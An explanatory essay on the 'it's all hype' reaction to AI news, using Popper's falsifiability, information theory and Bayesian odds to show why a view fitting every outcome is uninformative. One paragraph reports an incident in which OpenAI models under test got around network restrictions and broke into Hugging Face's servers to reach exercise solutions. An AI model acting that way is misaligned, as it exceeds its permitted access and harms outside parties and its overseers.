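# "It's all hype": why an explanation that fits every outcome carries no information

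## What people mean by "it's all hype"

Hype is talk about a technology that goes beyond what the evidence supports, usually from people who benefit from the attention. Critics have found it in the promotion of self-driving cars, genetic engineering, cryptocurrencies and, most of all in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Often the charge is specific and anyone can check it, such as the charge that a product doesn't do what the company promised.

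People also say "it's all hype" more loosely, as a response to any news, even opposite outcomes. If a company reports that its system has done something impressive, they call the report advertising. If the company or one of its employees reports that the system is dangerous, they call that fear-mongering, which they also count as advertising because only a powerful product could be so dangerous. If the system fails, they take the failure as proof that it never had any substance.

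Few writers hold this view in full, but several came close to parts of it in the autumn of 2026. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. In a post quoted by Newport (2026) in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

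The bluntest reply came from Jones (2026), writing for Pull the Plug, a British campaign against the harms of AI. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* dismissed the warnings as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and said that Coxon had offered no evidence. Jones then listed failed predictions: Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and Elon Musk's man on Mars. Jones added older warnings about lost jobs and loss of control, saying that none of those had come true either. On this account, warnings are promotion, and so are failed predictions, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

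Jones doesn't dismiss every warning as hype, though. Jones calls the threat from AI "very real" where it concerns bioweapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and objects to exaggeration partly because it makes those dangers harder to take seriously. When a new catastrophe is in the news, Jones admits to having "no idea whether it's actually catastrophic" or whether a company is about to sell shares. The suspicion seems to leave readers with the same uncertainty.

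In *The extinction pitch*, which the socialist magazine Jacobin first ran as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour (2026) argues more carefully than either title suggests. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but disagrees with it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to continue a text, and Seymour thinks it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. On this view, researchers who speak of a model's "goals" are describing a regularity in its behaviour, and the extinction stories depend on treating that description as if it named a real inner cause. This may be wrong, but it is an argument about machines, and its strength doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial motives.

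The two-sided pattern is easier to see in Seymour's treatment of an incident from July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual refusals relaxed, when the models broke into the servers of another AI firm, Hugging Face. Seymour concludes that the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to do, that "nothing went rogue", and that OpenAI cannot have been unhappy with the coverage. But by Seymour's own account, OpenAI had set the models exercises, and the models inferred that the solutions were on Hugging Face's server and got around the restrictions on their network access to reach them. Whether that was following instructions depends on how broadly one reads them, and the publicity OpenAI got doesn't help settle the question.

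Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in the business magazine Fortune that a warning can be true and still work as marketing (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). Serazio argues that companies with enormous valuations need to look as if they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing looks more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Serazio recalls that an open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in building more powerful systems, raised much the same alarm, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed. The article calls the warnings "part of that sell, intentional or not". This claim is about the warnings' effect on buyers and investors, so showing that they are sincere does not refute it. The claim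 also leaves open whether AI is dangerous, so citing the article as a reason to stop worrying goes further than Serazio does.

None of these three writers dismisses a demonstrated achievement as advertising, though Seymour's remark about the coverage might count. A reader can assemble the full pattern from several such articles even if no single author holds it. A single sentence sometimes comes close to expressing it, as when Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, describes predictions of both extermination and utopia as "the most overheated AI hype".

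### Hype and criti-hype

Definitions of hype differ on whether accuracy matters. Bachman (2026), in *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, uses the Merriam-Webster definition, "promotional publicity of an extravagant or contrived kind". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses a stricter definition from earlier scholarship, in which hype means misrepresenting and inflating what AI can do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) focuses on the future, defining hype as over-promising that always benefits some people and harms others, and that sometimes leads to a breakthrough but often doesn't.

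*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026) rejects accuracy as the test of hype. It argues that hype is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it entrenches the industry by concentrating power and resources there, speeding AI into one sector after another, and leaving the public little say over the direction. This may all be right, but an accurate statement could have the same effects, so calling a statement hype in this sense does not imply that it is false.

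The meaning of "criti-hype" has drifted further. Lee Vinsel, of Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A post on Doug Belshaw's blog, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, reproduces the passage. Vinsel was writing about critics outside the industry, including journalists and academics with grants to study the "risks" of one emerging technology after another. Vinsel thought these critics accept the promoters' picture of extraordinary change and only turn the benefits into dangers, as if they take the press releases and "cover them with hellscapes".

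Vinsel accuses the critics of failing to check the promoters' claims, an accusation that holds only where those claims were inflated. Someone who draws frightening conclusions from an accurate account of a technology is not engaged in criti-hype.

In the 2026 articles the culprits are different people. Jones defines criti-hype as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, so that the promoter and the critic are now the same person. Seymour quotes Vinsel's wording but applies it to company insiders. The older sense survives in Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, who argue that protesters against "AI" lump very different technologies into a single autonomous agent, and so confirm the picture that the companies want to sell. (They use the newer sense as well: industry leaders, in their account, cultivate the alarm because it certifies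 the power of the product.)

Luccioni and LaCroix also point out that the utopian and apocalyptic stories share a premise, the scaling hypothesis, which says that AI performance grows with the size of the model. This is a good observation, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Two opposed camps may share a premise because one copied it from the other without checking it, which was Vinsel's worry, or because it is true.

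### Five claims that share a phrase

Sorting the people who talk about hype has not gone well. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided the AI debate into a camp that finds AI "real and dangerous" and a camp that finds it "fake and it sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that Newton had got wrong both who the sceptics are and what they think. It works better to sort the claims, since one person can hold several of them. At least five go under the name of hype:

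- The technology does less than stated. This sets a statement beside what the technology does. Seymour's thesis that language models have no goals is a claim of this sort.
- Its makers exaggerate. This sets what the makers say beside the evidence they have for saying it, so an exaggeration can still turn out to be true. Bachman, a mathematics professor, grants that people in business meet it constantly, in promised productivity miracles and in products that don't exist, but reports that in academic circles calls to resist AI hype are far more common than the hype.
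- Its market value is too high. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), an interview with the writer Cory Doctorow, joins this to a rejection of the doom stories, under a headline about what it will take to "pop the bubble". Serazio's remark that the business model is still speculative belongs here too.
- Warnings about it serve its makers. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Whether that is a reason to disbelieve the predictions is a separate matter.
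- Attention to it hides present harms. Branko Marcetic makes the case in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), adding that overstated abilities have encouraged the use of AI in war and health care before it was ready.

Writers often conclude more from their evidence for these claims than it supports. One claim is that warnings about AI serve the companies that make it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and says the timing was no coincidence. A deal of that size takes some time to negotiate, so the order of the two events proves little. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported for Axios that the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish".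 That is good evidence that the warnings had not frightened investors off, but weaker evidence that they had drawn investors in.

The claim about present harms divides people who otherwise agree. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries real risks, and thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is just as sure that AI will not exterminate anybody and as concerned about what the companies are doing now, but thinks the fear may help the movement against them. If Merchant is right, the extinction story draws attention to present harms rather than away from them. The two share nearly every premise about the technology and disagree about how the public will react, which is an empirical question.

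A publication can also run both sides. Eight days before it published Seymour's piece, the same magazine ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the existential risks of AI as real and calls for managing them by constraining the industry's power.

### How the claims come apart

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 shows that one of the five claims can be false while another is partly true. The company published AI-generated work on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved and reported solving special cases of a further 27%. For 42%, there was a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. By the time of the review, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another fourteen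 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens by saying that the same work from a human would mean "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

The claim that the technology does less than stated is wrong on the main point, because the machine solved many problems that mathematicians had left open.

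The claim that the makers exaggerate has more support. Leech and colleagues note that the 372 came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, a rate of roughly 9%, whereas an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. OpenAI disclosed the prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the same ten, it released compressed summaries of the model's attempts and called them "reasoning traces", a label Leech and colleagues dispute. These are fair complaints about how a company presents its work, but the proofs are still valid. The release hardly bears on whether investors pay too much for OpenAI, since a firm that can prove theorems can still be overpriced.

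### A claim, its rival, and a change of mind

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and for years one of the best-known sceptics of the AI industry, responded to the same release in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had said almost nothing about its method, but he did not call the results advertising. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Or it might be a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data, in a field where a computer can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever".

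The first idea is to compare a claim with its rival. It is more useful to ask which of the two accounts the results better support than to ask only whether the results are impressive.

If the system is general, it should also do well at work that no computer can check, such as planning a laboratory experiment. If Marcus's account is right, it should do well at mathematics but disappoint elsewhere.

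The last idea is how evidence changes a probability. Suppose that after reading Marcus, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is general. Statisticians call this the prior. The reader then learns that the same system has planned a series of experiments better than trained chemists do, which is much more likely under the general account than under the other. The probability should rise, perhaps to 60%, and this new figure is called the posterior. If the system had planned the experiments badly, the probability should have fallen. Another hundred Lean-checked proofs would barely change it, because they are expected under both accounts.

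## Falsifiability and the objections to it

Some explanations fit every possible result. Karl Popper encountered several in Vienna in 1919, when he was doing social work with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled telling Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit this theory. Adler explained the case by his theory without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

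The joke's point is that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of his theory and then counted it as support. A thousand such cases showed only that he could interpret them that way.

Popper's friends admired Karl Marx and Sigmund Freud in much the same way. A Marxist found confirmation on every page of the newspaper, even in what it left out. Both groups could also use their theory to explain why others rejected it. Marxists attributed the disbelief to class interest and Freudians to a repression that needed treatment.

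### Two men and an eclipse

Popper illustrated the problem with two imagined men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something socially valuable. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue.

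Either story sounds reasonable when told alone. But if someone had asked Adler beforehand what a man with strong feelings of inferiority would do at the water's edge, nothing in the theory, as Popper presents it, would have favoured one answer over the other. When Popper (1983) returned to the example in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he cited a psychoanalyst, S. Bernfeld, who had admitted that Freud's theory predicts only that a man will either repress or sublimate, not which he will do.

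Admirers of these theories thought the best argument for them was that they fit every outcome. Popper came to see that "this apparent strength was in fact their weakness".

Popper contrasted them with Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that the sun's gravity bends light, so stars close to the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse, photograph the same stars again at night, and measure the difference. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by the risk, because photographs that clearly showed no shift would have refuted the theory. (He admits in a footnote that this is simplified. About half the shift also follows from older physics if one treats light as a stream of projectiles, so the size of the shift mattered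 too.) Few in his circle believed that Einstein's theory was true, so they were not contrasting a true theory with false ones.

Unlike Adler's psychology, Marx's account of the coming revolution had made testable predictions, and in Popper's view they had failed. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed again.

People often summarize this with a line they credit to Popper, "a theory that explains everything, explains nothing". The attribution is doubtful. QuoteWise's *A theory that explains everything, explains nothing* gives Popper's name but no book or page, and Agent Smith (2022), in *A Theory That Explains Everything Explains Nothing*, a philosophy forum thread, says the source isn't clear. The line isn't in Popper's own account of Adler and Freud, where one would most expect it, and it is harsher than what he says there. Popper thought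 much of what they said was of considerable importance and might one day belong to a testable psychology, but he objected that their clinical observations could not support their theories.

### A property of statements and a rule for people

Popper's remedy was to ask what a theory forbids. Falsifiability, in his strict sense, is a relation between a theory and possible reports of observations. He calls a report that some particular thing happened at a particular place and time a basic statement. If B is the set of all basic statements, and F(T) is the part of B that contradicts a theory T, then T is falsifiable exactly when F(T) is not empty. (Popper also held that a theory says more the more it forbids, and built a measure of content on that idea.)

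A statement can be falsifiable even if the reports it forbids are false. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts the report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in a Vienna park between ten and eleven on the morning of 16 May 1934. Popper adds that this report is false.

But a definition cannot stop someone from protecting a theory against every counterexample. Someone shown a black swan can say that it isn't a swan, because swans are essentially white. The sentence "all swans are white" hasn't changed, but this person no longer lets any observation contradict it. Popper therefore adds that anyone who puts a theory forward as empirical should say, before the test, what would make them give it up.

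This distinction separates Popper's two complaints from 1919. He thought Adler's theory forbade nothing. Marx's theory did forbid something, and Popper objected to how the Marxists responded when it happened.

### Claims that face the evidence in bundles

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued, before Popper wrote anything, that no experiment tests a physical theory in isolation. To derive a prediction about photographs from Einstein's theory, one also has to assume, among other things, that the telescope kept its focus between the two sets of pictures and that the plates did not warp. Call the theory T, these auxiliary assumptions A and the predicted observation O. If T and A are both true, O should appear. If O doesn't appear, T and A are not both true, but logic alone can't establish whether T, A or both are false.

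A defender of T can therefore always blame A. On this view, Einstein's theory looks as safe from refutation as Adler's. Some writers have drawn much larger conclusions from related arguments. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* mentions the sociologist H. M. Collins, who took the gap between theory and evidence to support the view that the world does little to constrain what we believe.

Popper answered that he had never claimed otherwise. He had written in 1934 that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because one can always add a new auxiliary assumption. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, even if people never agree on whether anyone has made that observation.

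Popper also pointed out that scientists do reach decisions. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, the positive charge was spread through the whole atom. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, students of Ernest Rutherford, fired alpha particles at very thin gold leaf and found that roughly one in twenty thousand came back. Rutherford likened this to a fifteen-inch shell bouncing back off tissue paper and hitting the person who fired it. Even this result was not logically impossible on Thomson's model, but Rutherford and some other physicists, including Niels Bohr, decided that the model had failed, and Rutherford proposed an atom with a nucleus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that Popper compared such decisions to the verdict of a jury, which has to reach one by following rules and evidence, even though it may be wrong and can be appealed.

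This disposes of the charge that Popper had overlooked Duhem's problem, but it has a cost. If people can rescue any theory by adjusting its assumptions, logic alone cannot separate Einstein from the Marxists. Much then depends on what the defenders do after a failure. An astronomer who blames a warped plate has said something that a colleague can check by measuring the plate. (Popper's student Imre Lakatos later built a whole account of science on the difference between good and bad repairs.)

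### Statements about existence and chance

Some statements fail Popper's test because of their form. One of his examples is "There is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear." A successful performance would verify it. After a failed one, a believer can say the magician left out an essential detail, and no number of failures will contradict the statement.

Popper accepted that such statements are unfalsifiable. One example is "there is a black swan somewhere", whose denial, "no swan is black", is falsifiable. Since the denial of nonsense is also nonsense, "unfalsifiable" cannot mean "nonsensical". Popper used this argument against readers who thought he was offering a test of meaning.

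The claim that "there's a trick behind it somewhere" in an impressive AI demonstration has the same form as the claim about the devil. A few failed searches for a trick do not refute it. It becomes falsifiable when the speaker names the trick. For example, if the speaker says the test questions were in the training data, someone with access to the data can check.

Statements of probability are hard to falsify for another reason. "This coin is fair" rules out no sequence of tosses. Twenty heads in a row has a probability of (1/2)^20, about one in a million, but things that improbable do sometimes happen. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed a rule of method that investigators should treat a sufficiently improbable result as though the statement had ruled it out, if they can reproduce the result.

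Suppose an investigator decides in advance to reject the claim that the coin is fair if ten tosses all come up heads. A fair coin will do this with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the test is sound and its rate of false rejection is known beforehand. But an investigator who sees the result before deciding what counts as too improbable can reach either verdict. Part of the answer to the problem of probability is therefore again a rule about conduct, requiring investigators to set the criterion for rejection before they see the result.

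### Was Freud's theory unfalsifiable?

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thought Popper was wrong about Freud. In an interview with Simply Charly, *Testing Freud* (2010), he calls Freud's theory "demonstrably falsifiable". His favourite example was Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. If the claim is right, someone who is openly and actively homosexual should not suffer from paranoia, so a clear case of such a person with paranoia would count against Freud.

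Popper eventually conceded some of this. In 1974 he still maintained that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers" (quoted in *The degeneration of Popper's theory of demarcation*). In a note dated 1980, he admitted that he had put it too strongly, because his editor, W. W. Bartley, had shown him that Freud's account of paranoia does exclude some behaviour. He added in his defence that this account was not part of the basic theory he had been criticising, and that Freud could in any case say that a patient who did not fit the account was "not really paranoid, or not fully active".

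The second defence is weak. A defender of any theory could say something similar about any awkward observation. This is Duhem's point, and Popper did not think it made physics unfalsifiable. A critic of Freud has to show that he actually argued this way.

Popper makes a better case with *The Interpretation of Dreams*, whose main thesis is that dreams fulfil wishes. Patients brought Freud dreams in which a wish was frustrated, and he explained one group of them as fulfilling the patient's wish that Freud should be wrong. Other patients had dreams that suited the theory. Freud sometimes called these "obliging dreams", and Popper points out that they fulfilled a wish to please the analyst. Dreams therefore counted as confirmation whether they agreed with the theory or contradicted it.

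Nightmares gave Freud more trouble. Early in the book he says there is "no great difficulty" in meeting the objection that nightmares do not look like fulfilled wishes. Near the end he assigns anxiety dreams to the psychology of neuroses, outside the psychology of dreams. Nine years later he added a note to the early page, scolding readers for obstinately failing to see how he had met the objection. Popper blames Freud for not admitting that he had changed his mind, rather than for changing it.

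There is some evidence on the other side, but it is disputed. In 1915 Freud published a case of paranoia that he described in the title as running counter to psychoanalytic theory, and Grünbaum took this as a sign that Freud would question his theories in light of facts. Larsson (2024) thinks Freud probably invented the story, and notes that the patient in an earlier paper on "screen memories" was Freud himself.

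Grünbaum's own objection to Freud was that the evidence is bad. In his 1998 lecture *A century of psychoanalysis*, he criticizes Freud's claim that people have a universal tendency to forget what is disagreeable. Freud conceded elsewhere that distressing things are particularly hard to forget, and Grünbaum complains that Freud never dealt with this. Grünbaum thought that what patients said in analysis could not supply the missing evidence, because analysts may have influenced it by suggestion. Popper had the same worry, and cites Freud's remark that patients adapted their dreams to their doctors' favourite theories: Freud's patients dreamt mainly of sexual impulses, Adler's of mastery, and those of Wilhelm Stekel, another early analyst, of rebirth.

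Sass (1998) is probably right that whether Freud's theory ruled out nothing or ruled out things that happened depends on the claim. Freud's explanation of paranoia may yield predictions that observers can refute, but many of his other claims do not. "Freud's theory", like "AI hype", covers a large collection of claims, so a single verdict on all of them will be wrong about some.

### Laudan's case against drawing a line

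Popper wanted a criterion that separates science from everything else. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), Larry Laudan argued that philosophers had never found a criterion that fits all the sciences and only the sciences, and had no prospect of finding one.

Falsifiability is too broad a test of what counts as science. Grünbaum's example in the interview is "the moon is made of green cheese", which is falsifiable but not part of science. The creationist claim that the earth is a few thousand years old is also falsifiable, and geologists have refuted it. Popper's criterion would count this claim as scientific, which is not the result that people who use the criterion wanted. Laudan and Grünbaum both thought it better to drop the label "scientific" and ask whether there is good evidence for the claim.

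Popper had partial answers. He never offered falsifiability as a mark of truth or good sense. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, for example, is false but still scientific. He also didn't believe in a sharp line between science and metaphysics. Decades before Laudan's paper, Popper wrote that atomism began as metaphysics and gradually became science, while Ernst Mach's attempt to do physics without matter or atoms moved in the opposite direction. Mach's approach started as a respectable scientific theory and survived among philosophers after Einstein's work of 1905 had undermined it.

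Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends Popper differently. In *Popper on pseudoscience* (2015), she argues that he never thought logical falsifiability was enough to make a theory scientific, so his view doesn't count astrology as science. This fits what Popper wrote about Marxists and about astrologers, whom he accused of keeping their prophecies vague. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that a theory belongs to empirical science "if and only if it is falsifiable". He seems to have held both views at different times, and the one Mayo attributes to him is easier to defend.

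The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* says that work on the demarcation problem waned after Laudan's "death certificate", but Pigliucci observes that philosophers are still debating it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most people who work on the question now agree that Popper's solution fails, and "science" is hard to define except by family resemblance, meaning a set of overlapping traits that no single definition captures.

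However, a critic can object to a theory without drawing a line between science and non-science. *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (2006) quotes Ryan Nichols, who argues against intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Nichols objects that the theory "doesn't imply anything at all", meaning that no definite claims follow from its principles. He doesn't call it unfalsifiable or unscientific. Laudan's argument doesn't answer this objection, which concerns what the theory says rather than whether to call it science.

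### Two ways to say "AI is hype"

Popper insisted that an untestable theory may still be important. He thought nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths, and he called Freud's book on dreams a great achievement even while criticizing its arguments in detail. An untestable claim can be true and meaningful, but its holder cannot cite observations as support for it. Someone who holds an untestable version of the belief that AI is hype may be right, but this week's news is not evidence for it.

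Whether the belief can be tested depends on what the person means by "hype". If someone called OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 hype and meant that most of the claimed proofs would fail when mathematicians checked them, the claim was falsifiable, because a review could find that most of the proofs held up. Leech and colleagues soon published such a review, so the claim was wrong, but it had been a legitimate one to make.

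Suppose the same person replies that the proofs may be valid but the release was still publicity. This could easily be true, but it is a claim about motives rather than mathematics. In its most general form, it resembles another of Popper's examples, "All human actions are egotistic, motivated by self-interest." No generous act can refute that sentence, because one can always suppose a selfish motive behind the generosity. Likewise, no announcement can refute "Everything an AI company announces is promotion," because one can suppose a desire for attention whether the company announces a success or a danger. Adler's account of the two men and the child explains opposite actions in the same way, using a feeling of inferiority instead of a desire for attention.

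"AI is hype" could mean several different things, and the speaker may not have decided which. It is practical to ask them, before the next result arrives, what they would expect to see if they were wrong. This is Popper's demand, and the philosopher Antony Flew put much the same one to religious believers. Some critics will name a task that they think no AI system will manage by a given date, which can be checked. Others will say that the companies would advertise that success too, in which case they should not count the next failure as evidence for their view either.

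## Why a view that fits every outcome carries no information

Weather forecasts illustrate Popper's idea that the more a theory rules out, the more information it carries. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "It will rain tomorrow between three and four" also rules out a day on which the only rain falls at noon, so it carries more information. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing, so it carries no information about the weather.

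The more informative a forecast is, the more likely it is to be wrong. Popper accepted this and concluded that a theory is scientifically better the more improbable it is, because probability and informative content "vary inversely", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The theory also has to survive its tests, so he wasn't recommending wild guesses.

### Measuring how much a claim says

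The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) put this idea into numbers in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They took the content of a sentence to be the possibilities it rules out. Their example is a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant can be any of four kinds, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "a is female" rules out 32 of them. "a is a young man and b is a young woman" rules out 60.

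To turn this into an amount, let p(h) be the probability of a claim h before anyone has looked. Their first measure is the probability of everything the claim rules out:

cont(h) = 1 − p(h)

If all 64 results are equally likely, "a is female" scores 0.5, and the sentence about both a and b scores 60/64, or about 0.94.

This measure behaves oddly when facts arrive one after another. Suppose someone learns a series of independent yes-or-no facts, each with even chances. The first has a cont of 1/2, but the second adds only 1/4 and the third only 1/8, although each seems to tell the person just as much as the one before. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore added a second measure:

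inf(h) = −log2 p(h)

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each independent fact now adds one bit, so "a is female" is worth 1 bit and the sentence about a and b is worth 4. They kept both measures because they thought the everyday notion of an amount of information mixes two ideas.

A tautology, a sentence that logic alone makes true, scores zero on both measures. "a is male or female" has a probability of 1 and rules out none of the 64 results. "Either the AI system will pass its next test or it won't" also scores zero, as does "17 × 19 = 323". Carnap and Bar-Hillel grant that some people might learn something from the arithmetic, but their measures describe an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics.

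A sentence that rules out exactly one of the 64 results carries almost no information (0.02 bits), yet it is falsifiable, since that one result would contradict it. Measuring information in bits distinguishes it from a sentence that rules out many results, which Popper's yes-or-no criterion does not do.

The scores depend on the starting probabilities. Giving all 64 results the same probability is the simplest choice, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel rejected it for scientific use because it makes experience useless for prediction. If all results are equally probable, learning that a and b are both young doesn't change the probability that c is young. People who start with different probabilities will disagree about how much information a claim carries, but they will still agree that a tautology carries none.

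### The contradiction at the top of the scale

At the other end of the scale, "a is male and a is not male" rules out all 64 results. Its probability is 0, so its cont is 1, the highest possible, and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, and wrote that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". Information in their sense does not have to be true, so a false sentence that rules out many results is still highly informative.

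Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, calls this the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox. On the older theory, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon", which is true. Floridi's repair is to score a claim by its distance from the actual situation. Call the distance d. An exact and complete truth has d = 0, a tautology has d = +1 and a contradiction has d = −1. For a claim that is true but vague, d is the share of possible situations that the claim allows. For a false description, d is minus the share of its details that are wrong. The informativeness of the claim is then

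1 − d²

so a tautology and a contradiction both score zero.

Floridi uses a model of the same size as the census, with three individuals and two properties. A complete description has six details, and one that gets a single detail wrong has d = −1/6 and scores 0.97. A true statement that rules out only one of the 64 situations has d = 63/64 and scores 0.03. So a slightly wrong description can score higher than a true statement that rules out very little. People treat forecasts in a similar way. If there are nine people in the library, "ten people in the library" is a useful answer, while "there is someone in the library" isn't much use.

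Floridi's repair depends on d, which nobody can work out without already knowing the actual situation, so his score can be used to grade a claim afterwards but not to decide whether to believe it. He also suggests a more modest remedy, which is to keep cont but apply it only to claims whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. That is enough here, because the dispute about hype concerns claims that fit nearly every outcome, and the two theories agree about those.

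### Comparing a claim with its rival

People who say "It's all hype" are usually making a claim about companies, investors or the press, so the view is not a tautology, and parts of it may be improbable enough to earn a good score. The objection is only that it has no implications for the particular result it is being used to explain, or only implications that the opposite view shares. Bayes' rule makes this objection precise.

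Let H be the hype view, R its rival and E a piece of evidence. P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. There are two ways to write the probability that H and E are both true, and they must be equal:

P(H|E) P(E) = P(E|H) P(H)

The same equation holds with R in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)]

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, compares two theories by multiplying the odds between them before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. The result is the odds after the evidence. The evidence affects the odds only through this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

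A view can be open to evidence even if no outcome would strictly contradict it, a point that is easy to miss when reading Popper. Suppose a pass has a probability of 0.2 on one view and 0.8 on its rival. Both views allow a pass, but it is four times as probable on the rival view, so a pass should shift opinion towards the rival. A view becomes immune to evidence when it fits each outcome exactly as well as its rival does.

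### One test and three answers

Suppose an independent laboratory is about to test an AI system on problems new to the system, with a pass mark fixed in advance. A journalist gives a probability of 0.5 to the view that the system can do what its maker advertises, and 0.5 to the view that it's all hype. If the first view is right, the probability of a pass is 0.8, since even an able system can fail. Before the test, the journalist asks a critic who holds the hype view how probable a pass would be if the critic were right. The answer depends on what the critic means by hype.

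If the critic means that the advertised ability isn't there, the probability of a pass under the hype view might be 0.2. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. A pass moves the journalist's odds from even to 1 to 4, so the probability of the hype view falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's second measure shows how much information such a test gives. Before the test, each view has a probability of 0.5, so finding out for certain which is right would give the journalist one bit. After a pass, finding out that the hype view is right would give −log2 0.2 = 2.32 bits, and finding out that the rival is right would give −log2 0.8 = 0.32 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.72 bits. After a failure, the two views swap values and the average is the same. The test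 therefore gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about which view is right.

A more cautious critic might put the probability of a pass at 0.5. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5/8 and lowers the probability of the hype view to 0.38, while a failure has a ratio of 5/2 and raises it to 0.71. The test now provides 0.07 bits of information on average, about a quarter as much as before.

Or the critic might say 0.8. That is sensible if they think the system works but the company's promises about the economy are absurd. A critic who thinks everything the company does is promotion, including building systems that pass tests, would also say 0.8. Both likelihood ratios are 1, so the journalist stays at 0.5 whatever the result.

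| The critic's probability for a pass | Hype view after a pass | Hype view after a failure | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The laboratory's independence matters. If the company had chosen the test and would only have published a pass, news of a pass would be likely whichever view was right. Even the critic who expected failure could then reasonably ignore the news, and the problem would be with the test.

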